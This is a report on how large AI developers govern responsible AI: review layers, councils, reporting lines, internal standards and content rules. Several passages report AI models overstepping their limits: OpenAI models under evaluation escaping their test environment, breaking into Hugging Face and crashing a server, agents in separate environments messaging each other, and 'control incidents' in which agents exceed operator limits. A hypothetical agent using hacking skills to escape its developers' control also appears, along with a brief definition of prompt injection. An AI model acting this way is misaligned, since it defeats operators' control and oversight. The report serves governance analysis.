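# Responsible AI programmes inside large AI developers: governance from research to post-launch monitoring

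## What responsible AI programmes are and how they developed

A responsible AI programme is the set of people, rules, reviews and tools by which a company manages the risks of the AI it builds and uses. Staff study what could go wrong with a planned system, write rules for it, test it, add safeguards, decide whether to release it, and watch what happens once people use it. Google and Microsoft publish the fullest accounts of this work.

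Responsible AI has no settled definition. Google, in *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, acknowledges that a widely accepted one "has remained elusive" and offers its own in two parts: reducing risks, and using AI to improve lives and tackle social and scientific problems. Companies devote a good share of what they publish under this heading to the second part. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its annual account of responsible AI, has pages on flood forecasting and eye-disease screening as well as on testing and launch reviews. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), treats risk management as a key component of responsible AI, and the programmes' rules and reviews mostly deal with that component.

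### Everyday harms and severe risks

Most of the work concerns everyday product harms, such as offensive or sexual content, wrong answers, leaks of private information, and bad advice to a vulnerable person. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives an example from Copilot Health, a service that answers health questions. A user describes calf pain and does not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. The reply could be factually correct and still unsafe, because the missing detail changes what the pain might mean. Such harms are common enough that a company can learn about them from user complaints and usage records, and correct the product as it goes.

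The most capable models pose severe risks, including help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over a system. Developers cannot wait for harm to reveal these risks, so they test whether a model has the dangerous capabilities and set thresholds in advance. Google's policy for such risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without mitigation. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework similarly covers capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety at scale.

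Severe risk and product safety overlap. Google recently added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to systematically and substantially change what users believe or do in direct conversation. Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy requires product teams to stop chatbots from acting too much like people and to help users avoid emotional entanglement. Both policies deal with a chatbot's influence over its user. A company that treats one as a matter of severe risk and the other as a matter of product safety has to make sure that the two sets of reviewers talk to each other.

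### Why one model passes through several reviews

Microsoft divides its AI technologies into three layers: models, platform services and applications. A model is a trained system, such as MAI-Image-2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. Microsoft's platform service, Foundry, lets developers build and run software that uses models. An application is the product people use, such as Bing Image Creator. It may combine several models, including some from other companies.

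MAI-Image-2 went through checks at all three layers. Microsoft reports that its developers filtered explicit violence and child abuse imagery out of the training data and then tested the model. Before customers could use it on Foundry, staff ran further central evaluations and added classifiers (models that label a request or an image as allowed or disallowed) and stricter filters for imagery involving children. For Bing Image Creator, teams added checks on users' prompts, instructions that steer the model in doubtful cases, and automated judges that scan the finished images. Assessment teams reviewed the results at each release checkpoint.

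A model and the applications built on it need separate reviews because the risk depends on things that differ between them, such as who the users are and what safeguards surround the model. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) contrasts a creative tool for artists with a scientific tool for predicting natural disasters, both of which could use the same model. Google therefore has a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, approve model releases, while separate expert reviews and forums deal with the many applications.

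A poor result at the model layer need not stop a launch either. The predecessor, MAI-Image-1, produced some harmful pictures when testers ran it without safeguards and gave it adversarial prompts. Microsoft added filters, tested again and released it. The arrangement works only if each team knows what the others have done. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the framework, warns that people in charge of one part of the process often cannot fully see or control the rest, so later decisions can undo careful work done earlier.

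An AI agent is a system that uses a model to plan and carry out actions, such as browsing a website or sending an email. Microsoft treats agency as a capability that runs across all three layers. It has a small model designed to operate a computer, a platform service for building agents, and applications that contain agents. Agent-specific requirements can therefore apply to an agent more than once before it reaches users.

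### The order of the work at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft organises its programme around the four functions in the NIST framework, which is voluntary and applies to organisations of any size or sector.

1. Govern: the organisation writes policies, assigns roles, trains staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and decides how much risk it will tolerate. NIST treats this as a function that runs through the other three.
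2. Map: staff establish what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and how people might misuse it. They should then know enough for a first decision on whether to build or deploy it at all.
3. Measure: staff test the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, and record the risks that they cannot measure. NIST recommends involving people who did not build the system, because independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest.
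4. Manage: the organisation ranks the risks and responds to each by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. It documents the residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards, and plans for incidents, including how to switch the system off.

NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed order, although it expects most users to start with mapping once governance is in place. It also lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so two companies could carry out all four functions conscientiously on the same model and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. A company that says its programme aligns with NIST is therefore describing its process without specifying how much risk it accepts.

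Microsoft adds two stages to these four functions. The first is a release stage, in which central reviewers verify that teams have dealt with the risks, and the second covers mapping, measuring and managing after release. In NIST's text, the decision to proceed is one item under manage. Copilot Cowork, for example, is an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings inside a user's Microsoft 365 account. Reviewers mapped its main risks, including prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page change what the agent does. The product team measured the agent's resistance with custom evaluations. To manage the remaining risk, they required the user's approval before the agent sends or changes anything, unless the original request already gave permission. Microsoft then released Cowork to an early-access group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

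Google describes seven layers instead. The table gives them in Google's order. The last column is an approximate match that neither company draws itself.

| Google's layer | What the work consists of | Nearest stage at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Studying current and emerging risks, including those of robots and agents | Map |
| Policies and frameworks | Writing content rules, a Prohibited Use Policy and frameworks for severe risks | Govern |
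| Testing | Large-scale evaluations, and red teaming: deliberate attempts to make a system fail | Measure |
| Mitigation | Training models to follow the policies; adding filters around them; expanding in phases to new languages and regions; extra protection for under-18s | Manage |
| Launch review and reporting | Expert judgement on whether the safeguards suffice; publication of model cards, which document a model's purpose, tests and limits | Release; manage, for the documents |
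| Monitoring and enforcement | Automated and human checks after launch, user feedback, detection of misuse | Post-release |
| Governance forums | Launch forums for models and applications; a council of senior managers and board members on long-term risks | Govern; release |

The two accounts are more alike than their labels suggest. Google lists its governance forums last, but these forums approve launches, so they cannot come last in practice. One real difference in scope is that Microsoft's rules now have a chapter on other companies' AI applications that it deploys for its employees or on its public websites, while Google's seven layers concern Google's own models and products.

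New labels are also weak evidence that practices have changed. In 2024 Google presented a four-phase lifecycle of research, design, govern and share. Red teaming, risk assessment and monitoring after launch were all part of the govern phase, and Google still describes the four phases on its policy website alongside the 2026 report.

### The company reports as evidence

Companies write these reports about themselves and choose the examples. The reports are fairly good evidence that a forum, policy or team exists, since employees, customers and regulators could contradict a false claim. They are much weaker evidence that the forum or policy changes what the company releases. Google does not say how many launches its reviewers refused or delayed. It calls Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet", which compares it with Google's earlier models.

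Microsoft publishes more numbers, but most of them measure activity. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases before release. It variously describes this figure as products and features reviewed, releases assessed, and cases that teams submitted for expert guidance, which could involve different amounts of scrutiny. It tends to report results less precisely. For example, staff manually reviewed more than 2,000 pictures from MAI-Image-2 and found "only a very small number" potentially harmful, but Microsoft does not give the number.

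Admissions deserve more weight, because a company gains little by inventing them. Microsoft acknowledges that a stricter child-safety setting on MAI-Image-1 blocked some harmless pictures. It also discloses that outside researchers found a way to reach files through Copilot, its AI assistant, without leaving an entry in the customer's main audit log. Microsoft says it could investigate using other records and found no evidence of harm to customers, but these claims again rest only on its word.

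### From published principles to rules for agents

The programmes began with short public statements of values. Google published its AI Principles in 2018 and revised them in 2025. Also in 2018, Microsoft commissioned an assessment of how AI affects human rights. Microsoft has six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. An engineer cannot tell from a word like "fairness" what to test or who must approve the result. Microsoft wrote its first internal Responsible AI Standard, with requirements for product teams, in 2019 and updated it in 2022. It also has a central review of Sensitive Uses, meaning uses that could seriously affect someone's life opportunities, safety or human rights, with case records going back to 2019.

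These early rules suited the machine learning of their time, when staff could usually assess one model, its training data and one defined use. Generative AI made that harder because a single model can draft a contract, write code and answer a medical question. In 2023, NIST published its framework and Microsoft formalised a set of generative AI requirements. That year, Google DeepMind researchers also proposed evaluations to give early warning of dangerous capabilities in more powerful general-purpose models. By 2024, Google was using that work to inform decisions about training and deployment. Formal frontier frameworks built on the same idea, including one Microsoft published in February 2025.

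Attention then turned to agents in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft argues that evaluations of individual models and one-off assessments now catch less, because risk increasingly depends on which tools an agent can use, what permissions it has, what it keeps in memory and how its actions combine. Microsoft's Sensitive Use cases have also shifted towards agents. More than 30% of the roughly 450 cases in the year to June 2026 involved agents or similar autonomy, and those 450 make up close to a quarter of all cases since 2019.

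Microsoft responded by rebuilding its Standard around core requirements for every model, platform service and application, with extra requirements for particular scenarios such as frontier models, agents and emotionally sensitive conversations. This lets the company revise the rules for agents without revising the rest. Google published security principles for agents in May 2025, and has since built a closed imitation of the web where testers can attack its agents without putting the public internet at risk.

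Government guidance has moved more unevenly. NIST is revising its 2023 framework, partly because the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework's "Govern" function currently has a category on diversity, equity and inclusion.

Separate guidance specific to agents came in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the standards institute NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA). The title follows a presidential order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

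The document contains ten voluntary practices for what the agencies call a control incident. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and those actions compromise the limits the operator set. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Much of that work happens before a launch review, so a programme that manages incidents only from release would start too late.

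## Assigning authority: teams, committees and reporting lines

A company has to decide who can stop a risky test or launch, what information they can see and who can overrule them. It can put its risk specialists in a central team or inside product groups, and it can let them block a release or only advise on it. They may report to research, product, legal, policy or the board.

Each way of assigning authority has drawbacks. A central team can compare risks across products and does not depend on a product manager for its budget, but it may learn about a feature late. Specialists inside a product group hear of plans early, but their manager usually wants the product to ship. Product teams can ignore reviewers who only advise. Giving reviewers a veto prevents this, but it also gives product teams a reason to tell them as little as possible.

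Large developers combine these arrangements. The table lists their main bodies as described in Microsoft's and Google's 2026 reports, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page as of March 2026, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

| Body | People | Role |
|---|---|---|
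| Microsoft: Responsible AI Council | Corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott | Oversees the programme at quarterly meetings |
| Microsoft: Office of Responsible AI | Central specialists | Guides teams on sensitive uses and new capabilities |
| Google: Launch Review forum | A forum inside Google DeepMind | Approves model releases |
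| Google: Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility | Checks DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles; advises teams |
| Google: AGI Safety Council | Led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg | Works on extreme risks from future AGI systems |
| Google: AGI Futures Council | Senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Makes recommendations to the board and management |
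| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Leaders from several parts of the company | Recommends safeguards for the most capable models |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Board members | Oversees safety decisions; can delay a release |

### Microsoft's central office and its champions

Microsoft's Council meets quarterly for oversight, so it cannot decide every release itself. Its vice presidents rely on selected leaders in each division to put policy changes into practice. Below these leaders are the champions, employees in product groups who provide expertise and help colleagues follow the Responsible AI Standard day to day.

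The Office of Responsible AI works on the harder cases. It runs the Sensitive Uses reviews and, since 2025, an Emerging Technologies programme that gives teams early guidance on capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as memory and agents that operate a computer.

At Microsoft, an employee planning a release answers a few factual questions, and the company's system then assigns requirements to match the level of risk. Microsoft argues that this helps non-specialists, and it has added quality control to check that the assessments are appropriate. Whoever writes the rules for sorting releases by risk also has a good deal of authority. If the rules mistakenly class a release as low-risk, a specialist may never look at it closely.

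Referrals also depend on certain groups of staff. Members of the responsible AI community who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the Sensitive Use cases in the year to June 2026. This may be because their work is riskier than average or because they are better at recognising cases that need review.

Microsoft describes the Office's role in these reviews as guidance, so it is unclear who decides when a product team disagrees. The programme's leaders regularly meet the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, although that committee clearly has many other subjects to cover.

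### Who can block a release at Google and OpenAI

Google is more explicit about approval, since the Launch Review forum must consent before any new model is released. The AGI Futures Council has more senior members but less formal power. It only makes recommendations, on topics including technical safety, security, international standards and spreading the benefits of AGI. Its members can still act in their other roles as directors or executives.

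OpenAI assigns advice, decisions and oversight to different groups. The Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, oversees the decision.

The committee took its present form in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until its concerns are resolved. Kolter said in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only threats to human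 survival.

The committee's legal position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI finished turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had allowed this on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, examines those conditions in detail. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the corporation, and can require safeguards up to and including halting a release. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

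This is an unusually strong arrangement on paper. The scope of the committee's authority depends on what counts as a safety or security question, and according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those terms. Kolter's broad reading would let the committee stop a chatbot that harms its users' mental health, while a narrow reading might leave that decision to product managers.

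Regulation has added another reporting line. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for it in the EU, where the Irish company's own board oversees severe risks. The Safety Advisory Group and several senior officers may propose changes to the framework, but OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are needed. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight.

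Not For Private Gain objects that this newer framework no longer makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group's recommendations still inform the written justification for accepting a risk, and the framework refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for how deployment decisions work. But the newer framework, which regulators can enforce, gives the group a looser role than the older one OpenAI wrote for itself.

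### Google's changing reporting lines

Google has moved its responsible AI staff several times. In 2018 it set up a Responsible Innovation team to apply its AI Principles to products. The team's experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice worked with product and engineering teams, according to Google's profile of the team's founder, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In February 2021 the company put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the change as an attempt to stabilise the groups working on ethics research and products.

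Google separated the teams again in April 2024. Chief executive Sundar Pichai was bringing the work of building large models together in Google DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees, he announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would move there too, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams, which he did not name, had recently joined the central Trust and Safety team, where Google was spending more on testing. He expected the changes to make responsibility and accountability clearer.

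DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026. Pichai and Demis Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up the daily running of the laboratory to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, so one executive is responsible for both the models and the main product that uses them.

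Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move the AI responsibility team, about 90 people, from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy, in early September. The team tests models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and studies how people use chatbots and how the conversations affect them psychologically.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relays the Journal's account of the staff's objections. They feared for the independence of their research and worried about losing track of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports a related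 worry that the team would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing them closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products. According to the Russian news report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), Helen King, who leads the team, said that it would keep its focus, its headcount, and its access to DeepMind and to computing power. She also said that Google would continue to support publishing its research externally.

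The objection about access seems stronger than the objection about independence. King can promise that testers will still receive the models, but it is harder to promise the casual knowledge that comes from working beside developers, such as which new ability surprised them last week. Google relied on this argument in 2024, when it moved responsibility staff closer to the models. By 2026 it prioritised having the responsibility teams near one another. Both aims are sensible, but the second move gave up some of the contact with developers that the first was meant to provide.

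The effect on the team's independence is less clear. Inside DeepMind, the team worked in an organisation whose head has to ship Gemini. A reporting line outside the laboratory could protect testers from that pressure, and the same critics might have welcomed a move to an independent risk department elsewhere in Google. But the team moved to global affairs, whose staff argue with governments about how to regulate these models, and a finding that Gemini helps with weapons or harms vulnerable users could make their job harder. King's assurance about publication is therefore the most important one to track, because outsiders can see whether the team keeps publishing unwelcome results.

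Almost all of this evidence comes from unnamed employees and company statements made before the move took effect. Some staff asked to transfer because of the move and were refused, which is the strongest sign of how seriously they took it.

### A central risk team or separate specialists at OpenAI

OpenAI faced a similar choice that summer. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report. According to a correction in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the two accounts agree that senior staff lead the work on separate subjects, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks. OpenAI says that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

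The Next Web makes a fair case for this design. Warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers can influence a system during development. But it also raises the concern that no single team now has a full view of the risks. This matters most for risks that span more than one team's area. For example, an agent that uses hacking skills to escape its developers' control is both a cybersecurity problem and a loss-of-control problem, and either specialist could reasonably expect the other to deal with it. Much of the handling of such risks then depends on whether Jain has the time and staff to coordinate the teams' work.

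Reorganisations can also leave a company's written rules out of date. The May 2026 framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the officers who may propose changes to it. By August, Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, had moved to work on self-improving AI.

The new arrangement did not stop OpenAI from slowing its next model, Astra, in August, after the company found that Astra's cyber capabilities might reach the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so it is hard to credit any particular team or committee.

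### How employees raise concerns

Committees depend on employees below them to report problems. Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy and process in the past year, partly to cover concerns about AI, and hopes the change will make employees more confident about raising them. Responsible AI is also a prominent topic in its latest business conduct training, which 99% of employees have completed. When Microsoft announced the policy change, it did not say how many people had used the channel or what came of their reports. The training completion rate is a poor substitute for that information, since an employee can finish the course and still expect trouble for speaking up.

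OpenAI may detect a safety incident through escalation by an employee, automated monitoring or user complaints. Staff then follow an internal response plan that sets out how to assess the incident's severity and whom to notify.

Events in 2026 showed that such a route can fail even when nobody hides anything. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain compiled the earlier events from OpenAI's disclosures. In May a team noticed agents in separate test environments exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

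Employees had therefore seen warning signs for weeks. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee. The committee's best-known power is to hold back a release, but these models were still in testing, so a veto at launch would have come too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) now describes separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

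Google has given its staff mixed signals about dissent. In the same 2024 note in which he moved the Responsible AI teams, Pichai praised the company's culture of open discussion and told employees that work was no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Someone who thought a launch unsafe would have to guess whether an objection would count as open discussion or as disruption. In 2026 the responsibility team's members discussed their transfer on an internal message board. Their complaints became public through the Journal, which saw the discussion and an internal email.

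A newer option is to let employees talk to outside assessors invited by the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and how to resolve disputes. This could let engineers raise concerns with someone outside the management chain, although OpenAI still chooses the assessors.

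### Access, vetoes and appeals in practice

An organisation chart cannot show how much influence a reviewer has, so it helps to look at what reviewers can examine, whether a veto has ever changed a release, and who they can turn to if overruled. OpenAI's board committee is the best test case because a court and a campaign group have asked about it.

The committee's weak point appears to be its access to information. Its members are part-time board members, and company leaders brief them on the models they are supposed to judge. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, although it had hired people for grant-making and general operations. Without their own staff, members can ask good questions about a safety report but will struggle to notice what it leaves out. The campaigners want OpenAI to publish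 the committee's budget, staffing and access to the company's technology.

Better evidence that the veto has force comes from the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, where Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions. Testimony in court carries more weight than a company report, and neither Google nor Microsoft has published a comparable count. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what changed in the meantime.

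Kolter also said that the committee had met no pushback. This may be because OpenAI's leaders respect its judgement, or because it asked for delays only when they would do the company little harm. A refusal that disrupted a valuable launch would be stronger evidence of the committee's power than two requests that nobody opposed.

If OpenAI's leadership rejects a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, the board committee can still step in, provided that someone tells it about the disagreement. Its members also need enough distance from the leadership to side with the advisers. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the corporation's board, so the same people are responsible for the business and for checking it. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year from October 2025 to find at least one more director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board.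 By September 2026 it had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both joined both boards and run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

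## Turning principles into rules that product teams can follow

Reviewers who can delay a launch need criteria to judge it against, and engineers need to know those criteria in advance. A company's AI principles are too general for either purpose. Microsoft (2022) explained in the second version of its Responsible AI Standard that laws and norms had not caught up with AI, and that its product teams needed concrete guidance on what the company's six principles meant. The Standard divides the principles into 17 goals and gives most of them numbered requirements.

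### From a principle to a pass mark

Microsoft has since replaced its 2022 Standard, but the text is public and shows the steps clearly. Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that teenagers may use, and starts from the principle of reliability and safety. In the table, the goal and the requirement paraphrase the 2022 Standard. Everything below them is an invented example of what a product team might write.

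| Step | Content | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Reliability and safety | Company leadership |
| Goal | Find out in which conditions the system works reliably and safely, fix problems and inform customers | Central policy, research and engineering staff |
| Requirement | Define safe behaviour, the conditions of use and acceptable error rates | Central policy, research and engineering staff |
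| Definition | When a user shows signs of self-harm, the chatbot never describes methods and always points to help | Product team |
| Test | 3,000 simulated conversations in which a teenager hints at self-harm, some in slang and some only after a long chat about other things | Product team |
| Pass mark | No harmful reply in the 3,000, and false alarms in at most 5% of a separate set of harmless conversations | Product team |

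The number of test conversations a team needs depends on how rare a failure it wants to rule out. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply in one in 1,000 conversations where a teenager hints at self-harm, its chance of getting through 3,000 of them without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A clean run of 3,000 is therefore decent evidence that the true rate is lower than one in 1,000, provided that the simulated teenagers write like real ones. A clean run of 100 would prove very little, because the same chatbot would pass about 90% of the time. Even a rate of one in 1,000 may be too high, since it would mean 100 harmful replies a month if 100,000 teenagers a month hinted at self-harm.

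False alarms need a limit too. If one conversation in 100 involves self-harm and the chatbot wrongly treats 5% of the others as a crisis, about five in six of its crisis messages will go to teenagers who do not need them. A student who asked about the ending of *Romeo and Juliet* would get a helpline number, and might then ignore it later when they needed help.

Microsoft also told teams to list the conditions that affect safety, set an acceptable range for each, and identify any intended uses that call for a lower error rate. For the chatbot, these conditions could include the language, the length of the conversation and how reliably the company knows the user's age. Teams also had to record how long it would take to switch a feature off everywhere if an unexpected failure appeared after launch.

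If the chatbot misses its pass mark, the team has to work on the fault. If the chatbot still falls short, the team must reconsider what the product is for and change the documentation, which here might mean limiting the chatbot to adults. Some of the Standard's other goals are more lenient. For example, if a system fails its criteria for human oversight, the team can agree with its reviewers on a plan to manage the gap until it is closed.

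The 2022 Standard does not set acceptable error rates, which makes sense because a tolerable rate for a photo-sorting tool would be reckless for a chatbot that talks to distressed teenagers. But the team that wants to launch the product therefore proposes its own target. Reviewers who know the subject may object if the target is too weak, but others will probably check only that the form has been filled in.

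### Why Microsoft rebuilt the Standard

By 2025 Microsoft had supplemented the 2022 document with requirements for generative AI, written in 2023, and then with separate guidance on memory, agents that operate a computer, and models that handle several kinds of media. A team building an agent with a memory would have had to consult several texts. Microsoft's role had also become more complicated, because it now adapts models, builds products on them and uses other firms' products, and governments were passing laws that treat these activities differently. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws for the new version, which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped to write. Microsoft says the new version incorporates policies that used to be separate.

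The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. It has core requirements for each layer of technology: models, platform services and applications. The first requirement at every layer is to "know" the technology, which means working out which of its capabilities or uses trigger additional rules, called scenario requirements.

The teenagers' chatbot would have to meet the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for sensitive interactions. If it could also book cinema tickets, the requirements for agents would apply as well. The team behind the underlying model would have its own core requirements to meet, and the frontier requirements too if the model were capable enough. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says that some of the strictest measures apply to systems with the most significant cyber capabilities.

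This structure suits products that change. A homework helper with no memory might start outside the rules on sensitive interactions and come under them once the team lets it remember a student's worries from last week. But somebody has to notice the change. The 2022 Standard required teams to revisit their impact assessment at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new release stage.

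The Deployer Chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies. Microsoft knows less about how another firm built and tested its product, so teams begin with that firm's documentation. They then assess the risks of their own planned use, record the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead, and enter the application in an internal registry. They also need a way to override or halt the application. The documentation is the weak point, because teams can hardly plan around a limitation that the supplier left out.

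### Restricted uses and sensitive interactions

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI keeps a list of restricted uses, which it updates periodically, because some uses are too risky to leave to a product team's own criteria. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), these uses have specific limits, typically on developing or deploying the AI. The report distinguishes them from sensitive uses, which go to the Office for extra review, and from unsupported uses, which are foreseeable uses that Microsoft did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

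The word "restricted" has a stricter meaning in the new Deployer Chapter than in the 2022 Standard. Under the Standard, a team whose system matched a restricted use had to follow the requirements for that use and might still have been able to proceed, whereas the Deployer Chapter prohibits deployments in restricted categories. The Standard refers to its list of restricted uses without printing it, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much Microsoft rules out.

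Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and carry memory and personalisation from one session to the next. It limits humanlike behaviour and emotional entanglement, and requires stronger safeguards for young people. Microsoft's consumer products now have age-based access controls, parental controls, and set ways of responding when a user mentions suicide.

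It is harder to set a pass mark for these demands than for the rule about self-harm. A tester can usually tell whether a reply describes a method of suicide. But entanglement builds up over weeks through replies that may each look kind and harmless, so a test that scores replies one at a time would miss it. Microsoft and other members of a task force at MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, are still discussing how to define such psychological risks and measure whether safeguards help. For now, the policy probably works mostly through design choices, such as whether a chatbot may say that it misses the user.

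### Google's rules for outputs and for users

Google's content safety policies cover what its models and products produce, in areas such as child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information, while its Prohibited Use Policy covers what people may do with them. A chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous diet advice unprompted breaches the content policies, even though the user did nothing wrong. If a fraudster asks for a polite letter and uses it to defraud pensioners, he breaches the use policy, although the letter itself may be unobjectionable. Google can reduce content breaches through training and filtering, but it has to find breaches of the use policy largely by looking for patterns of misuse.

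Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) shows how the company turns such policies into launch requirements, which depend on a product's users, planned capabilities and type of output. An application that generates audio or video must include a reliable way of marking the content's origin, such as Google's SynthID watermark. One open to minors may face extra requirements on parental supervision and age-appropriate content.

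Product teams also need specific rules because general aims conflict. Google wants its Gemini app to follow the user's directions, adapt to the user's needs and safeguard the user's experience. These aims conflict when a 15-year-old asks for a 500-calorie daily diet, because a safe chatbot should not simply follow that direction. Engineers cannot settle the case from the three aims, so they need a content policy that covers eating disorders and specifies what the chatbot should do instead.

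### Meta's approved rules for chatbots

A detailed rule can permit harm. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what behaviour staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots when building and training them. The document allowed chatbots to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation, produce false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

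According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. A spokesman called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, but acknowledged that Meta had not revised some others that Reuters had raised. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them, and would temporarily limit teenagers' access to some AI characters.

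The spokesman's explanation is hard to reconcile with approval by three departments and an ethicist, although errors do get into long documents. The document also noted that the replies it allowed were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. It set a minimum, and staff who train and test a chatbot against a minimum can end up with a product that is not much better.

A tester who faithfully applied Meta's rules would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child, so better testing would not have helped. Someone has to question the definition of safe behaviour, but the people at Meta responsible for doing this had approved it. If a company publishes its detailed rules, parents, doctors and journalists can object before children encounter the product.

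### Thresholds for severe risks

Frontier frameworks differ from content rules because they start from what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such frameworks and identifies capability thresholds as a common element.

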